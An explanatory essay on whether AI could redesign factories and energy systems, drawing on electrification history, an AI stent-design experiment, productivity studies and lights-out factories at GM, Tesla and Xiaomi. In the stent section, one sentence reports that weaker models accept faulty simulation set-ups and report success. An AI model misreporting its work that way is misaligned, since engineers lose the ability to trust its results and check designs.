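# How far AI could autonomously redesign industrial production and energy systems

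## What it means to redesign production rather than replace workers

Industrial production is the work of the factories, warehouses, chemical plants and mines that turn materials into goods. The energy system is the network of power stations, grids and fuel supplies that powers them. Engineers have automated parts of both for more than a century, mostly by building machines that each do one narrow job and leaving the rest to people. Artificial intelligence (AI) lets machines do more kinds of jobs, because software that can see, plan and write its own instructions can take on tasks that no programmer could spell out in advance. It can also do some of the engineering, such as proposing the shape of a part or the layout of a factory floor.

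*Substitution* means that a machine takes over a worker's task while the plant, the process and the product stay the same. *Redesign* means that the owner changes the layout, the process, the product or the supply network because machines, not people, will do the work.

A workshop in China is a fairly pure case of substituting robots for workers. ZhaoFeng Mechanical, which makes wheel-hub bearings for cars, put 15 Kuavo humanoid robots from Leju Robotics at 15 workstations to load and unload parts. A loading cycle takes a Kuavo 35 to 40 seconds, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, against about 15 seconds for a skilled worker and as little as 10 for a fixed robot arm. The argument for the slower humanoid is that smaller firms often switch their lines between products, and a fixed arm cannot adapt directly when the tooling changes. Carmakers have a further reason to use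 humanoids, which is to avoid rebuilding their plants. Most of these plants were sized for human passages, heights and grips, and rebuilding one for conventional robots often costs more than the robots do, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech article on humanoids in car plants.

The case for redesign starts from the same fact but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how fast an economy could grow once software can do all human cognitive work, Binder (2026) argues that production requires so much dexterity today only because engineers designed every process around workers with hands. An electric screwdriver has a handle and a trigger because people hold it. A robot would not need to learn to squeeze the trigger if someone bolted the screwdriver to its arm. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*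 (2026) makes a broader version of this claim, that the largest gains from AI will come when people rebuild tasks, tools and environments around it. This forecast relies on the history of factory electrification.

Economists make a related distinction between task-level and system-level substitution. In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021), the leading examples of AI in large-scale use are user interfaces and engines that match consumers with products. These bring in hundreds of billions of dollars, yet no machine took over a particular person's task. Counting replaced workers would therefore miss much of what AI changes.

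### Limits that come from people and limits that come from machines

A *human constraint* is a limit that exists because people are present. A *machine constraint* is a limit that comes from the equipment. In a factory, the human constraints include aisles wide enough for two people to pass, benches at waist height, lighting, air at a bearable temperature and the end of the shift. The machine constraints include the need for a floor that can carry the weight of a press, the heat that motors must shed, the wear on cutting tools and the limited range of shapes a gripper can hold. The Kuavo robots can reliably hold parts with an inner diameter of 80 to 120 millimetres, which took about 15,000 training grasps to achieve.

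In a warehouse, a person's reach sets the height of the shelves, and walking speed limits how many orders one picker can fill. Robots that carry whole racks avoid both limits, but they need flat floors and time to charge. Cold storage is difficult for both, because people need thick gloves and warming breaks and the robots' batteries lose capacity.

A power plant employs few people for what it produces, and its human constraints are mostly in the control room and in maintenance. Operators can attend to only so many alarms at once, so designers simplify the displays. In a nuclear plant, radiation dose limits restrict how long a technician may work near the reactor. Engineers have long worked around such limits with remote manipulators, which Binder notes have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s. Large steam turbines, by contrast, start slowly because thick steel can crack if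 it heats unevenly, so removing the operators would not shorten startup.

A rough test for most cases is whether the limit would disappear if nobody ever came in again. The test picks out *human-presence overhead*, the canteens, changing rooms and car parks that a producer needs only because it employs people. The gap that engineers leave beside a machine for repairs is a less obvious case. While technicians do the repairs, the gap has to fit a person, even if the hall is otherwise empty for weeks. If robots did the repairs, the gap would remain, at whatever width the robots needed.

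Replacing workers with machines in an unchanged building keeps the constraints of a workplace designed for people and adds those of the machines. ZhaoFeng's robots had to cope with oil on the floor, shifting light and people walking past, and laboratory tests had not fully prepared them for these conditions.

### How deep a redesign goes

The shallowest redesign rearranges an existing site, for example by moving stations closer together, closing an aisle, mounting tools on arms or changing the timetable. ZhaoFeng is exploring having robots calibrate their positions outside working hours on a line with 26 to 28 workstations, which would add two to three hours of production a day. The plant manager can decide on most such changes alone and reverse them if they fail.

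Building a new site allows a deeper redesign, because the designers can choose the column spacing, floor strength, ceiling height and power supply to suit the machines from the start. But an owner whose existing plant still works must weigh the full price of a new one against the modest cost of keeping the old one running, and will often wait until the old one wears out.

The deepest redesign changes the product or the process itself. City News Service reports that humanoid robots will probably not assemble wiring harnesses, the floppy bundles of cable that run through a car, for at least another eight years. Carmakers that want robots to take over this job as it is now done must wait for better robot hands. A carmaker could reduce the need for better hands by redesigning the harness as short, stiff sections that a simple gripper can place. Engineers would then have to test the car again,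 suppliers would have to retool, and regulators or customers may have a say. Changing the product therefore affects people far outside the plant, unlike rearranging the factory floor.

### One assembly station, rebuilt

In this invented example, only the working hours and the robot's speed relative to a worker come from real cases. A worker at a bench fits a motor into a housing once a minute, for about 2,000 hours a year. The bench, standing space and a share of the aisle take up 10 square metres. The owner then puts a humanoid robot at the same bench, and it takes 2.5 times as long per unit, roughly the ratio at ZhaoFeng. Finally, the owner replaces the station with a closed cell that has no aisle or lighting. The tool is fixed to the arm, and the housing is held at whatever height and angle suits the arm. The cell takes up 4 square metres, including a gap for repairs, and matches the worker's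 pace of one unit a minute. A machine that never stops runs for 8,760 hours a year.

| Arrangement | Floor (m²) | Units per hour | Hours per year | Units per year | Units per m² per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, one shift | 10 | 60 | 2,000 | 120,000 | 12,000 |
| Robot at the worker's bench, one shift | 10 | 24 | 2,000 | 48,000 | 4,800 |
| Robot at the worker's bench, never stopping | 10 | 24 | 8,760 | 210,240 | 21,024 |
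| Rebuilt cell, never stopping | 4 | 60 | 8,760 | 525,600 | 131,400 |
| Rebuilt cell, idle a fifth of the time | 4 | 60 | 7,008 | 420,480 | 105,120 |

On a single shift the robot makes 40% of what the worker made, so it needs 5,000 hours a year to match the worker's output. Real humanoids have run for far fewer hours. The Figure 02 robot that BMW tried at its US plant in Spartanburg ran for a little over 1,250 hours in eleven months, according to Centrum.cz. ZhaoFeng's robots logged about 1,000 hours in a year, probably in total rather than each, since the 60,000 parts they made would take only 600 to 700 hours at their usual pace.

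The rebuilt cell makes about eleven times as much per square metre as the worker did, a factor of 4.4 from longer hours and 2.5 from the smaller floor. An owner could also get the longer hours by hiring four or five workers in rotation to cover all 8,760 hours of the year, as steelworks and chemical plants already do. In a plant already staffed this way, the rebuilt cell would raise output per square metre only 2.5 times, and the rest of the saving would be in wages. The cell also needs more than four times as many motors and housings as before, which it will get only if the machines that feed it run at night too.

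Estimates of how soon a robot pays for itself also depend on its hours and speed. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks of round-the-clock work, by doing 1,000 hours of human labour. A robot 2.5 times slower than the worker would need 2,500 hours, which is about fifteen weeks of continuous work or fifteen months on a single shift, excluding installation and repairs.

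### Who holds which step

The example would be the same whether a human engineer or an AI system designed the new cell. Designing and running a plant involves five *steps of authority*: setting the goal, proposing a design, checking it, approving it, and building or operating it. AI may hold some of these steps and people the others, so "autonomous" is uninformative unless we specify which steps AI holds. A controller that operates the valves in a cement plant unsupervised holds only the operating step, while software that designs a new cement plant for an engineer to review holds only the proposal step.

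A recent experiment shows how the steps of a redesign can be divided among people, AI and conventional software. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, the design of a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that a doctor expands inside a blood vessel to hold it open. The metal strains most at the bends of the mesh. People set the goal of lowering a high percentile of those strains. They also required the expanded stent to stay as wide inside as the original, shorten no more and use no more metal. The AI proposed up to three designs per round and could set about 1,650 values in the stent's computer model. It was limited to 15 simulations of about two hours each. Conventional software checked the designs by a procedure the researchers had written beforehand, and nobody intervened during a session.

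The best design lowered the strain measure by 32%, for $19 in model fees. Tosca, a commercial shape optimiser, lowered it by about a tenth on the same budget when it started from the original stent. The researchers also tested an earlier AI design, which had scored 25% better, in a more realistic simulation that the AI had not used. In that test, its strain was 14% lower than the original's. These gains are all in simulation, and other people are responsible for approving a stent for patients and manufacturing it.

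One could truthfully call those sessions autonomous, but the AI handled only one of the five steps. The quality of its proposals also depended on the check behind them. When the researchers shuffled the strain results between bends, the AI stopped aiming its changes at the bends that the simulation had found most strained. People still write the simulation set-up because weaker models accept faulty set-ups and report success, which is a good reason to hand over the checking step slowly.

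Software development, where AI is strongest, shows a similar division. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying how the AI developer Anthropic uses its own models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers were still in control and the models worked largely as research assistants. It also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

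The steps of authority also distinguish production designed for machines from design done by AI, which people often confuse. Human engineers may have designed the entire floor plan, racks and routes of a warehouse full of robots. AI designed the stent, but its new shape does not require a factory without workers. Fully autonomous redesign requires AI to hold most of the steps of authority and to change production itself.

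### What AI systems and robots can do in late 2026

In software, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents now complete 46% of the AI research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

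Engineering software is harder for AI agents. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 306 tasks in professional engineering programs. The best scored 44.7 out of 100, and only 3.6% of runs succeeded on tasks that required moving between programs. *EngiWorld* did not include GPT-6 Astra, so its scores may already be out of date. In *CADWorld* (Ma, Li and Li, 2026), a test of mechanical design, the best agent finished 17.5% of the tasks, against 87% for an expert. Part of the weakness seems to come from interfaces designed for people. The *CADWorld* agents had to work with screenshots and a mouse, and every model in *EngiWorld* did worse that way than with typed commands. The stent researchers' agent received text and tables instead of having to use the solver's menus.

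Robots lag well behind. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that GPT-6 Astra can teach itself to paint with a robot arm, using video shot from the robot's point of view. But a robot that does a task once is far easier to make than one that does it hundreds of times a day for years. More than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research. Robot hands are still less sensitive than human hands. Some of the remaining work is on durability. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends.

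## Electric motors in American factories, 1880–1930

The forecast that AI will bring the largest gains where people rebuild production around it draws on the history of the electric motor. American manufacturers first used motors to drive machinery in the 1880s, but for more than thirty years the motors did little to raise productivity. Output per hour of work then rose by more than 70% in the 1920s.

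### How the shaft set the layout

For most of the nineteenth century a factory had one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned every machine in the building. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes this system using engineers' reports of the time. The engine turned iron or steel "line shafts", about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried motion from the line shaft to shorter shafts and from there down to the machines. Other belts ran through holes in the ceiling to the floors above.

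Every machine had to stand in a row parallel to a shaft, whatever order the work followed. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Longer shafts wasted more, so owners had good reason to build several storeys close to the engine rather than spread out on one level. The shafts turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole plant. Fire spread through the belt holes. The shafting dripped oil, blocked the light and left no headroom for overhead cranes.

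Workers carried parts back and forth to suit the shafts, so the layout came from a machine constraint and the people adapted to it.

### From one motor to a motor on every machine

The earliest motors simply replaced steam engines. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the owners put motors in the basement beside the old steam engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts. The mill gained cheap power from a dam upriver, but the weaving floors did not change.

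In the 1890s some manufacturers divided the shafting into short sections and gave each its own motor, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. Managers could shut down one shop while the others ran, and lay out the shafts in any direction. The Keating Wheel Company built a factory in 1897 with six wings at right angles to the main building, which a single line shaft could hardly have served. Group drive typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal, but fuel made up only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a finished product, so the saving barely affected the price.

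The last step, unit drive, put a motor on each machine. Each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, so together the motors needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor driving the same group, and the equipment usually cost somewhat more. Removing the shafts let manufacturers place machines in the order of the work, which cut the handling of materials, and run cranes over any part of the floor. They could also extend a building without rehanging shafts or stopping production. Roofs no longer had to hold up heavy machinery, so buildings could be lighter and cheaper. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) adds that unit drive made single-storey factories practical, with material flowing through them in a line.

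F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. Engineers who spoke at technical meetings were probably reporting their successes, so the typical gain may have been smaller. Samuel Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

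Devine gives the following figures for American manufacturing. The last three columns are indexes, with 1879 set at 100.

| Year | Electric share of drive power | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital | Drive power per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 | 75 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 | 59 | 76 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 | 71 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 | 96 |

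Between 1909 and 1919 the electric share doubled, but output per unit of capital kept falling and recovered only in the 1920s. Nobody counted how many factories used each kind of drive, but the jump in drive power per unit of capital (last column) is what we would expect if unit drive, which uses many motors, was spreading. This suggests that the gains came from rearranging the factory and that electric power alone did little.

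David and Wright find that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so a few lucky inventions are unlikely to explain it. Capital per unit of output fell in all but two of 17 groups, and the fall tended to be larger where electrification had gone further.

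### Why it took forty years

The best-known explanation of the delay comes from the economic historian Paul David. He wrote *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) for economists puzzled by slow productivity growth amid a wave of inventions in electronics. In a passage that *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes, he pointed out that an observer in 1900 was as many years from Edison's first power stations as David's readers were from the first microprocessors. It would have been too early in 1900 to judge electricity a failure.

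His main reason for the delay was that the old factories still worked. Suppose, using invented figures, that an old factory makes a product for $85 in wages, materials and fuel, and that its owner has already paid for the building and shafts. A new electric factory has running costs of only $75 per unit but must also earn back $15 per unit for its building and machines, so its full cost is $90. A firm starting from nothing would choose the electric factory, since a new copy of the old one would cost $100 per unit. The owner of the old factory keeps it because $85 is less than $90. A redesign will replace a working plant only if the saving in running costs exceeds the whole capital cost of the replacement.

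Owners therefore tended to change over when they were building anyway, as many were during the investment boom of the 1920s. Devine found that electric utilities had more success with firms building new plants than with firms that already made their own power. One shoe factory in Maine ran on line shafts until 1962.

Power also had to become cheap and available. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. Larger steam turbines and wider networks lowered the utilities' costs, and David and Wright say factory electrification gained real momentum after 1914–1917, when rates fell substantially in real terms. By 1919 purchased electricity powered 57% of motor capacity. Small firms that had rented shaft power along with their floor space could now buy electricity directly.

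Few people knew how to design the new kind of factory. Installing motors did not raise output by itself, and from 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent manufacturers motors and included the engineering work for free. Even a manufacturer willing to scrap his plant in 1905 could not have bought much of the equipment that made the 1920s factory productive. In 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan called for a complete redesign of machine tools around the motor, but a 1928 textbook still described building motors into them as only a trend.

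AI would affect the causes of the delay differently. Software that proposes layouts and machine designs could shorten the kind of design work that took engineers years with unit drive. It would do much less to speed the replacement of plants that still cover their running costs, even if AI workers themselves spread faster than motors did, as some economists expect.

### Disputes over the parallel

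Some economists doubted that the history of the motor told them anything about computers. Daniel Sichel argued in 1997 that computers were too small a part of the economy for their weak effect on productivity growth to be a puzzle. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports his estimates that computer hardware earned about 0.9% of national output and software 0.7%. Even with these stocks growing by 15 to 17% a year, they added only about 0.26 percentage points to annual growth. David replied that this did not explain a larger mystery, the collapse in US total factor productivity growth from about 1.4% a year between 1929 and 1966 to 0.04% between 1966 and 1989. He is right, but the collapse is evidence only that something had gone wrong, not that computers were in a long transition.

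Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt worried that the transition might never end, with "growing pains" that "change in nature, but don't go away". This seems to me the more serious difficulty, because a theory that allows for decades of disappointing results is hard to refute until those decades have passed.

 

David and Wright warned that the matching statistics may be a coincidence, and that the electric case can justify patience with computers but doesn't show that a surge must follow. They also found a second cause of the 1920s surge. Industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, largely because the war and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe. This gave employers a strong reason to save labour and keep reliable workers, and the new factories let them do both.

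Britain adopted the same technology under different conditions. Capital per unit of output fell there in every manufacturing group between 1924 and 1937, much as it had in America, yet total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year. David and Wright attribute part of the gap with America to American schools, which supplied workers who could learn a succession of new routines, and to American employers, which kept them. Britain electrified faster once it had a national grid, and by the end of the 1930s it had roughly matched the American level. The first country to adopt a technology has to learn from its own mistakes, so the forty years America took are a poor guide to how long a country would need if it could copy a finished design.

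### Early losses from industrial AI

Economists call a dip in productivity followed by a rise the productivity J-curve. In the original version, much of the dip was measurement error. Firms that adopt a new technology spend heavily on training and reorganisation, which national statistics count as a cost rather than an investment. The statistics therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later, as Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* explains.

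McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for the curve in individual plants and concluded that the early losses are real. They worked with the US Census Bureau on a compulsory 2021 survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants, and also compared about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the AI it covered was machine vision, guided vehicles and software for jobs such as quality control and maintenance. About 23% of plants used any of it. Managers named cost as the main barrier (43%), followed by having no use for it (28%).

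The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use and reported effects per standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average plant and one that uses clearly more AI than most. Plants that used one standard deviation more AI had 1.3% lower total factor productivity than plants of similar size, industry, equipment and management. Within the same firm, greater AI use by 2017 was associated with a fall of about 2% in value added.

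Their largest estimate, a loss of 44%, needs more careful interpretation. Plants that chose AI may differ from the rest in ways that the survey missed, so the researchers looked for a factor that made AI easier to adopt without otherwise affecting output. They used whether the manager had named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants without that barrier scored only 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index, and their value added was about 6% lower. Attributing the whole difference to AI and scaling it up about twelvefold, to a full standard deviation, gives a loss of more than half in output per worker, or 44% in total factor productivity after allowing for capital. The estimate applies to the roughly 3% of plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on expertise.

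The method could also mislead because managers who have never considered AI have little reason to report a lack of AI skills. If better-run plants are more likely to have considered it, they will report this barrier more often, and the calculation will attribute to AI a difference that comes from how well plants are run. McElheran and colleagues controlled for management practices and education, and found no productivity gap in workshops and single-plant firms, where expertise did not predict AI use. These checks reduce the concern, but the 1 to 2% estimates are a safer guide to the average adopter.

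The later gains are smaller than the phrase "J-curve" suggests. By 2021, firms with one standard deviation more AI in 2017 had additional growth of about 0.8% in employment, 0.5% in revenue and 0.3% in output per worker. The measures differ, but a gain of 0.3% over four years does not make up for a loss of around 2%. The comparison also excludes firms that closed in the meantime, which makes the gains look larger. The researchers say they cannot tell from their data when adoption becomes a net benefit.

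The study estimates that firms older than about 13 years lost productivity when they adopted AI, while younger firms gained from the start. Among plants, the losses were concentrated in those more than 25 years old. This resembles the electric case, although worn-out buildings and machines seem to be only part of the reason. Old plants that adopted AI dropped management routines that had worked well, such as reviewing production figures with shop-floor workers and making sure that everyone knew the targets. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the old plants' productivity loss to this change. Plants that adopted AI also bought more robots, cut staff and held more half-finished goods, as one would expect if managers were rearranging production while trying to keep it going.

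## Factories that run without people on the floor

A lights-out factory is a plant, or part of one, that runs for long periods with no workers on the floor, so called because robots can work in the dark. Engineers have pursued the idea since the 1980s, when computer-controlled machine tools first made unattended production look possible. Two of the best-known attempts, at General Motors and Tesla, failed, and both companies had to put people back or scale down their plans.

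### General Motors and Tesla

In 1980 GM had 302 robots. Four years later it announced a "Factory of the Future" project that would raise the number to 14,000 by the end of the decade, according to Assembly Magazine. Roger Smith, GM's chairman, wanted a plant in Saginaw, Michigan, to run with no people. Mint's *The “ChatGPT moment” has arrived for manufacturing* reports that the robots could not tell car models apart, fit bumpers or paint properly, that costs ran far over budget, and that GM eventually closed the plant.

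This story of trouble with bumpers and paint probably merges two GM factories. Kochan (1988), in *‘Learning laboratory’ aims to perfect automation concepts*, described the Saginaw plant while GM was still building it. It made front-wheel-drive axles, so it had no bumpers to install. It was also small, a $52 million testing ground with 42 workers over two shifts, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *GM's Plants*. The story fits GM's car plant at Detroit-Hamtramck much better. That plant cost $500 million, opened in 1985 with 260 robots and 50 automated vehicles, and had a chaotic first year.

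The failure at Saginaw was less dramatic. By April 1988 the machining area was fully working, but the assembly area had barely started its trials and GM had not yet built the automated kitting system, which would gather the right parts for each axle. Machining is the easiest of these to run without people, because a clamp holds the metal in a known position. Assembly machines have to bring loose parts together, and kitting machines have to recognise and grip many different shapes.

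GM also ran a joint venture with Toyota, called NUMMI, in an old GM factory in Fremont, California. Toyota's managers added little new machinery. They cut the number of job categories, organised workers into teams and let them stop the line when they saw a defect. NUMMI became as productive as GM's high-tech plants. The University of Texas at Austin's *Failure Reasons* concludes that GM automated too fast for its staff to master the machines, and paid too much attention to wages and too little to inventory and defects. By November 1986 GM was cutting its plans for Saturn, its new small-car business. The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* quotes Saturn's president, Richard LeFauve, as saying that a plant could not start with "a big-bang approach".

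Tesla later bought the NUMMI factory and tried to introduce extensive automation there all at once. Before Model 3 production began in July 2017, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised a highly automated line that he called an "alien dreadnought". Tesla planned to make 5,000 cars a week, but by spring 2018 it was making about 2,000. Musk admitted that the company had relied too heavily on robots, and Korosec (2018), in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’*, reported that he was turning back to human workers.

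One failed system was a network of conveyor belts, which Tesla scrapped. Musk called it "crazy, complex" in an interview, according to BloombergQuint's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3*. Another was a robot that used a camera system to lay fibreglass mats on the battery pack. It often failed to pick up the mat, or put it down in a random place, and the line kept stopping. According to Live Science, part of the trouble was that its grip was less flexible than human fingers.

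Tesla's engineers tried to get a robot to handle fibreglass mats, which are limp and take a slightly different shape each time they are lifted. The engineers had assumed the car needed the mat, until Musk eventually asked whether it did. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on failures of automated systems, the company tested cars with and without the mat and found no difference in cabin noise. Tesla then removed both the mat and the robot. Workers would probably have fitted the mats for years without complaint, so nobody would have had a reason to question them.

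People went back to the jobs that required reaching and finger dexterity. Inverse describes a video of the later line in which a robot arm carries a worker on a chair in and out of the car so he can place parts inside.

### Xiaomi's phone plant at Changping

Journalists now most often cite a Xiaomi plant in Changping, a district of Beijing, as an example of a working "dark factory". Xiaomi is a Chinese company that makes phones, home appliances and cars. The plant opened in February 2024, according to Xinhua's *China's Xiaomi opens new factory in Beijing* (2024), and began mass production that July. It cost 2.4 billion yuan, about $330 million, and covers 81,000 square metres. Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder, said it had 11 phone lines and some lines for car electronics, and could make 10 million phones a year, according to Yicai's *Xiaomi Starts Mass Producing Phones at New USD330 Million Smart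 Factory*. An earlier pilot plant made about a million a year.

Assembling a phone at Xiaomi's smartphone factory takes more than 200 steps. Machines place tiny components on circuit boards, and robot arms slide up to 40 boards at a time into testing equipment. Other robots add cushioning and steel plates, attach the back cover and check that the phone is watertight. Finished phones then go into chambers that imitate long use, each holding more than 2,400 phones. Duc (2026) notes in *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* that having fewer people around keeps the air cleaner, which matters for very small parts, and that nobody has to work for long in the harsh conditions of the test chambers.

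Schmidt, in *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, compares one of these lines with a conventional one:

| | Conventional line | Changping line |
|---|---|---|
| Length (metres) | 600 | 310 |
| Employees | 450 | 220 |
| Phones per hour | 300 | 600 |
| Worker-minutes per phone | 90 | 22 |
| Phones per hour per metre of line | 0.5 | 1.9 |

The last two rows are calculated, and the worker-minutes assume that everyone counted works at the same time. On these figures, the line uses about 76% less labour per phone and is just over a quarter as long. The gain is large, but 11 lines with 220 people each would need about 2,400 people, which is hard to reconcile with a factory that runs in the dark.

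#### What the 81% measures

Xiaomi says the plant is 81% automated. New Atlas reports that Lei Jun has also said "100% of the key processes are automated". Both can be true only if the company does not count the work people still do as "key". Neither Schmidt nor Chiang, who visited for Malaysia's national news agency and wrote *One Smartphone Every Six Seconds* (2025), explains what the 81% is a percentage of. If it is the share of the 200 or so steps that machines carry out, people still do about 38 of them. If it is a share of labour saved, the figure depends on what Xiaomi compared the plant with. It is of little use for comparing Changping with other factories until the company defines it.

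#### One phone a second, or three, or six

Three different speeds circulate for the plant, and simple arithmetic shows how they relate.

| Pace | Phones per year if the pace never dropped |
|---|---|
| One phone a second | 31.5 million |
| One phone every six seconds | 5.3 million |
| 600 phones an hour on each of 11 lines | 57.8 million |
| Stated capacity, one phone every 3.15 seconds | 10 million |

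SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* calls "one phone per second" an exaggeration and calculates one every 3.15 seconds from the annual capacity. The six-second figure is almost certainly the pace of a single line, since 600 phones an hour is one every six seconds. Chiang attributes that pace to the whole factory and also gives its capacity as 10 million phones, but one phone every six seconds is only about half that many a year.

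The plant may reach one phone a second at its peak, since six lines at full speed would be enough. But 11 lines at full speed would make the stated annual capacity of 10 million phones in about 63 days. So either the lines stand idle for much of the year, most of them are slower than the one visitors see, or the stated capacity is far too low. Idle lines would mean the plant does not run around the clock, but the published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

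#### Who is still there

According to Duc, workers load components into the machines that mount them on circuit boards, and move finished phones to the packaging equipment. Schmidt reports that people clean camera lenses under a microscope in a clean room, and that technicians respond when the monitoring system raises an alarm. SlashGear also lists supervision and maintenance among the human jobs. The plant has managers too. In *Immersion Day at Xiaomi*, Basnet (2025) thanks a factory director, another director and two associate directors for showing students from Tsinghua University round the plant in April 2025.

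Cleaning a lens is hard to automate because the machine has to find a speck and remove it without scratching the glass. Moving phones to the packing machine would be easy to automate, but people probably still do it because their labor is cheap. Suppose, for illustration, that a worker paid $6 an hour takes ten seconds to move a phone. Each move then costs 1.7 cents in wages, and a $200,000 machine would have to move 12 million phones to pay for itself.

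Xiaomi's claims have little outside confirmation. Journalists visited at the company's invitation. Schmidt saw one line, could not take photographs and had to use Xiaomi's own pictures, and he lists Xiaomi as a source. His visit is good evidence that the robots exist and that people still clean lenses. A marketing director put the yield (the share of phones made correctly) at 99%, against an industry standard of 98%, but the only evidence for it is her statement. The staffing figures likewise come only from the company. Xiaomi now uses the term "dark factory" less often. All About Industries attributes this to Western media that focus on job losses, but having 220 staff per line would be sufficient reason to avoid the term.

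### Why long runs of one product suit empty factories

The places that do run unattended mostly make components. MTU, a German maker of aircraft engines, has a line for engine blades and vanes that can run by itself for up to 66 hours, enough to cover a weekend, according to Roland Berger's *Building autonomous factories to solve the labor scarcity challenge* (2026). Xiaomi says the moulding and sheet-metal sections of its newer air-conditioner plant in Wuhan normally need no human intervention, but it makes no such claim for final assembly.

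The reason is partly the number of things that can go wrong. If a phone line has 200 steps, makes 600 phones an hour, and each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, the chance that a phone gets through without a fault is 0.9999^200, or about 98%. About 12 phones an hour would hit a fault. The line performs 960,000 steps in an eight-hour night, so to average one fault a night it would need a failure rate of about one in a million per step. A machining cell that spends 20 minutes on each part, in ten steps, performs only 240 steps a night, so it would average one fault a night if each step failed once in 240 tries.

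A phone assembly line can reduce this problem by rejecting faulty phones and continuing to run, so only faults that jam the line need a person at once. Someone still has to find out why the rejected phones failed. At a 99% yield, a plant that makes 10 million phones a year rejects about 100,000 of them.

Making a variety of products causes more faults and brings people back to the floor for changeovers. In *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, Singh (2026) finds that the convincing results come from cells that make one part for weeks, with automatic loading, measurement during cutting and sensors for tool wear. A change in the product mix, or one fixture that drifts out of position, can stop these cells. Xiaomi says it can convert a line to a new phone in ten hours, down from a week. If each model runs for 30 days, changeovers take 1.4% of the time, down from 19%. If each model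 ran for only one day, ten-hour changeovers would take 29% of the time.

Equipment costs also favor long production runs. The same hypothetical $200,000 machine adds two cents to the cost of each part for a company that makes 10 million, and $40 for a workshop that makes 5,000. Owners with long, predictable orders can therefore recover the cost of sensors, inspection cameras and automatic waste removal, while workshops with short runs rarely can.

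The other reason people return is to make repairs. Running a plant empty at night requires predicting breakdowns, usually with a digital twin, a computer model of a machine that receives live data from it. Singh reports that many of these are dashboards with no way to act on the machine, so somebody has to be in the building to read them. A shift with nobody in the building needs a model that can order a tool change by itself, and few managers yet trust one to do so.

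Nieves (2026), in *The 'Dark Factory' Myth*, lists flexible parts, unexpected defects and new product launches as work that still needs people, even in the most automated car plants. He runs a robotics company, Plus One Robotics, and believes people and machines will work together in the future. He also reports that analysts expect at least one fully automated car assembly plant in China or the United States by 2030, though he thinks such plants will be rare and specialised. Roland Berger's list of obstacles is similar, with cables, tubes and packaging materials at the top. It advises manufacturers to simplify components and remove flexible parts early in product design, whereas Tesla removed the mat later in the process.

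### Robots that build robots

If robots could make and assemble all the parts of a robot, their number could grow without more workers. Existing factories automate much less of this work. A later section calculates how fast an economy might grow if robots could do all of it.

FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and controls for machine tools, has used its own robots to build robots for more than two decades. The figures people still cite, about 50 robots a day and up to 30 days without supervision, date from the early 2000s. The method suits industrial arms because they are made largely of machined metal parts and their designs change slowly.

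Humanoid robots are harder to build without people. At Agile Robots in Munich, which makes factory arms and a humanoid called Agile ONE, robots do much of the assembly, but people still put together the hands and do the final assembly (Koetsier 2026, *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots*). Robots cannot yet assemble the hands, which are also the part of a robot that most needs improvement. The company also depends on Chinese suppliers, so some of the work on each robot happens in other factories, which may be staffed differently.

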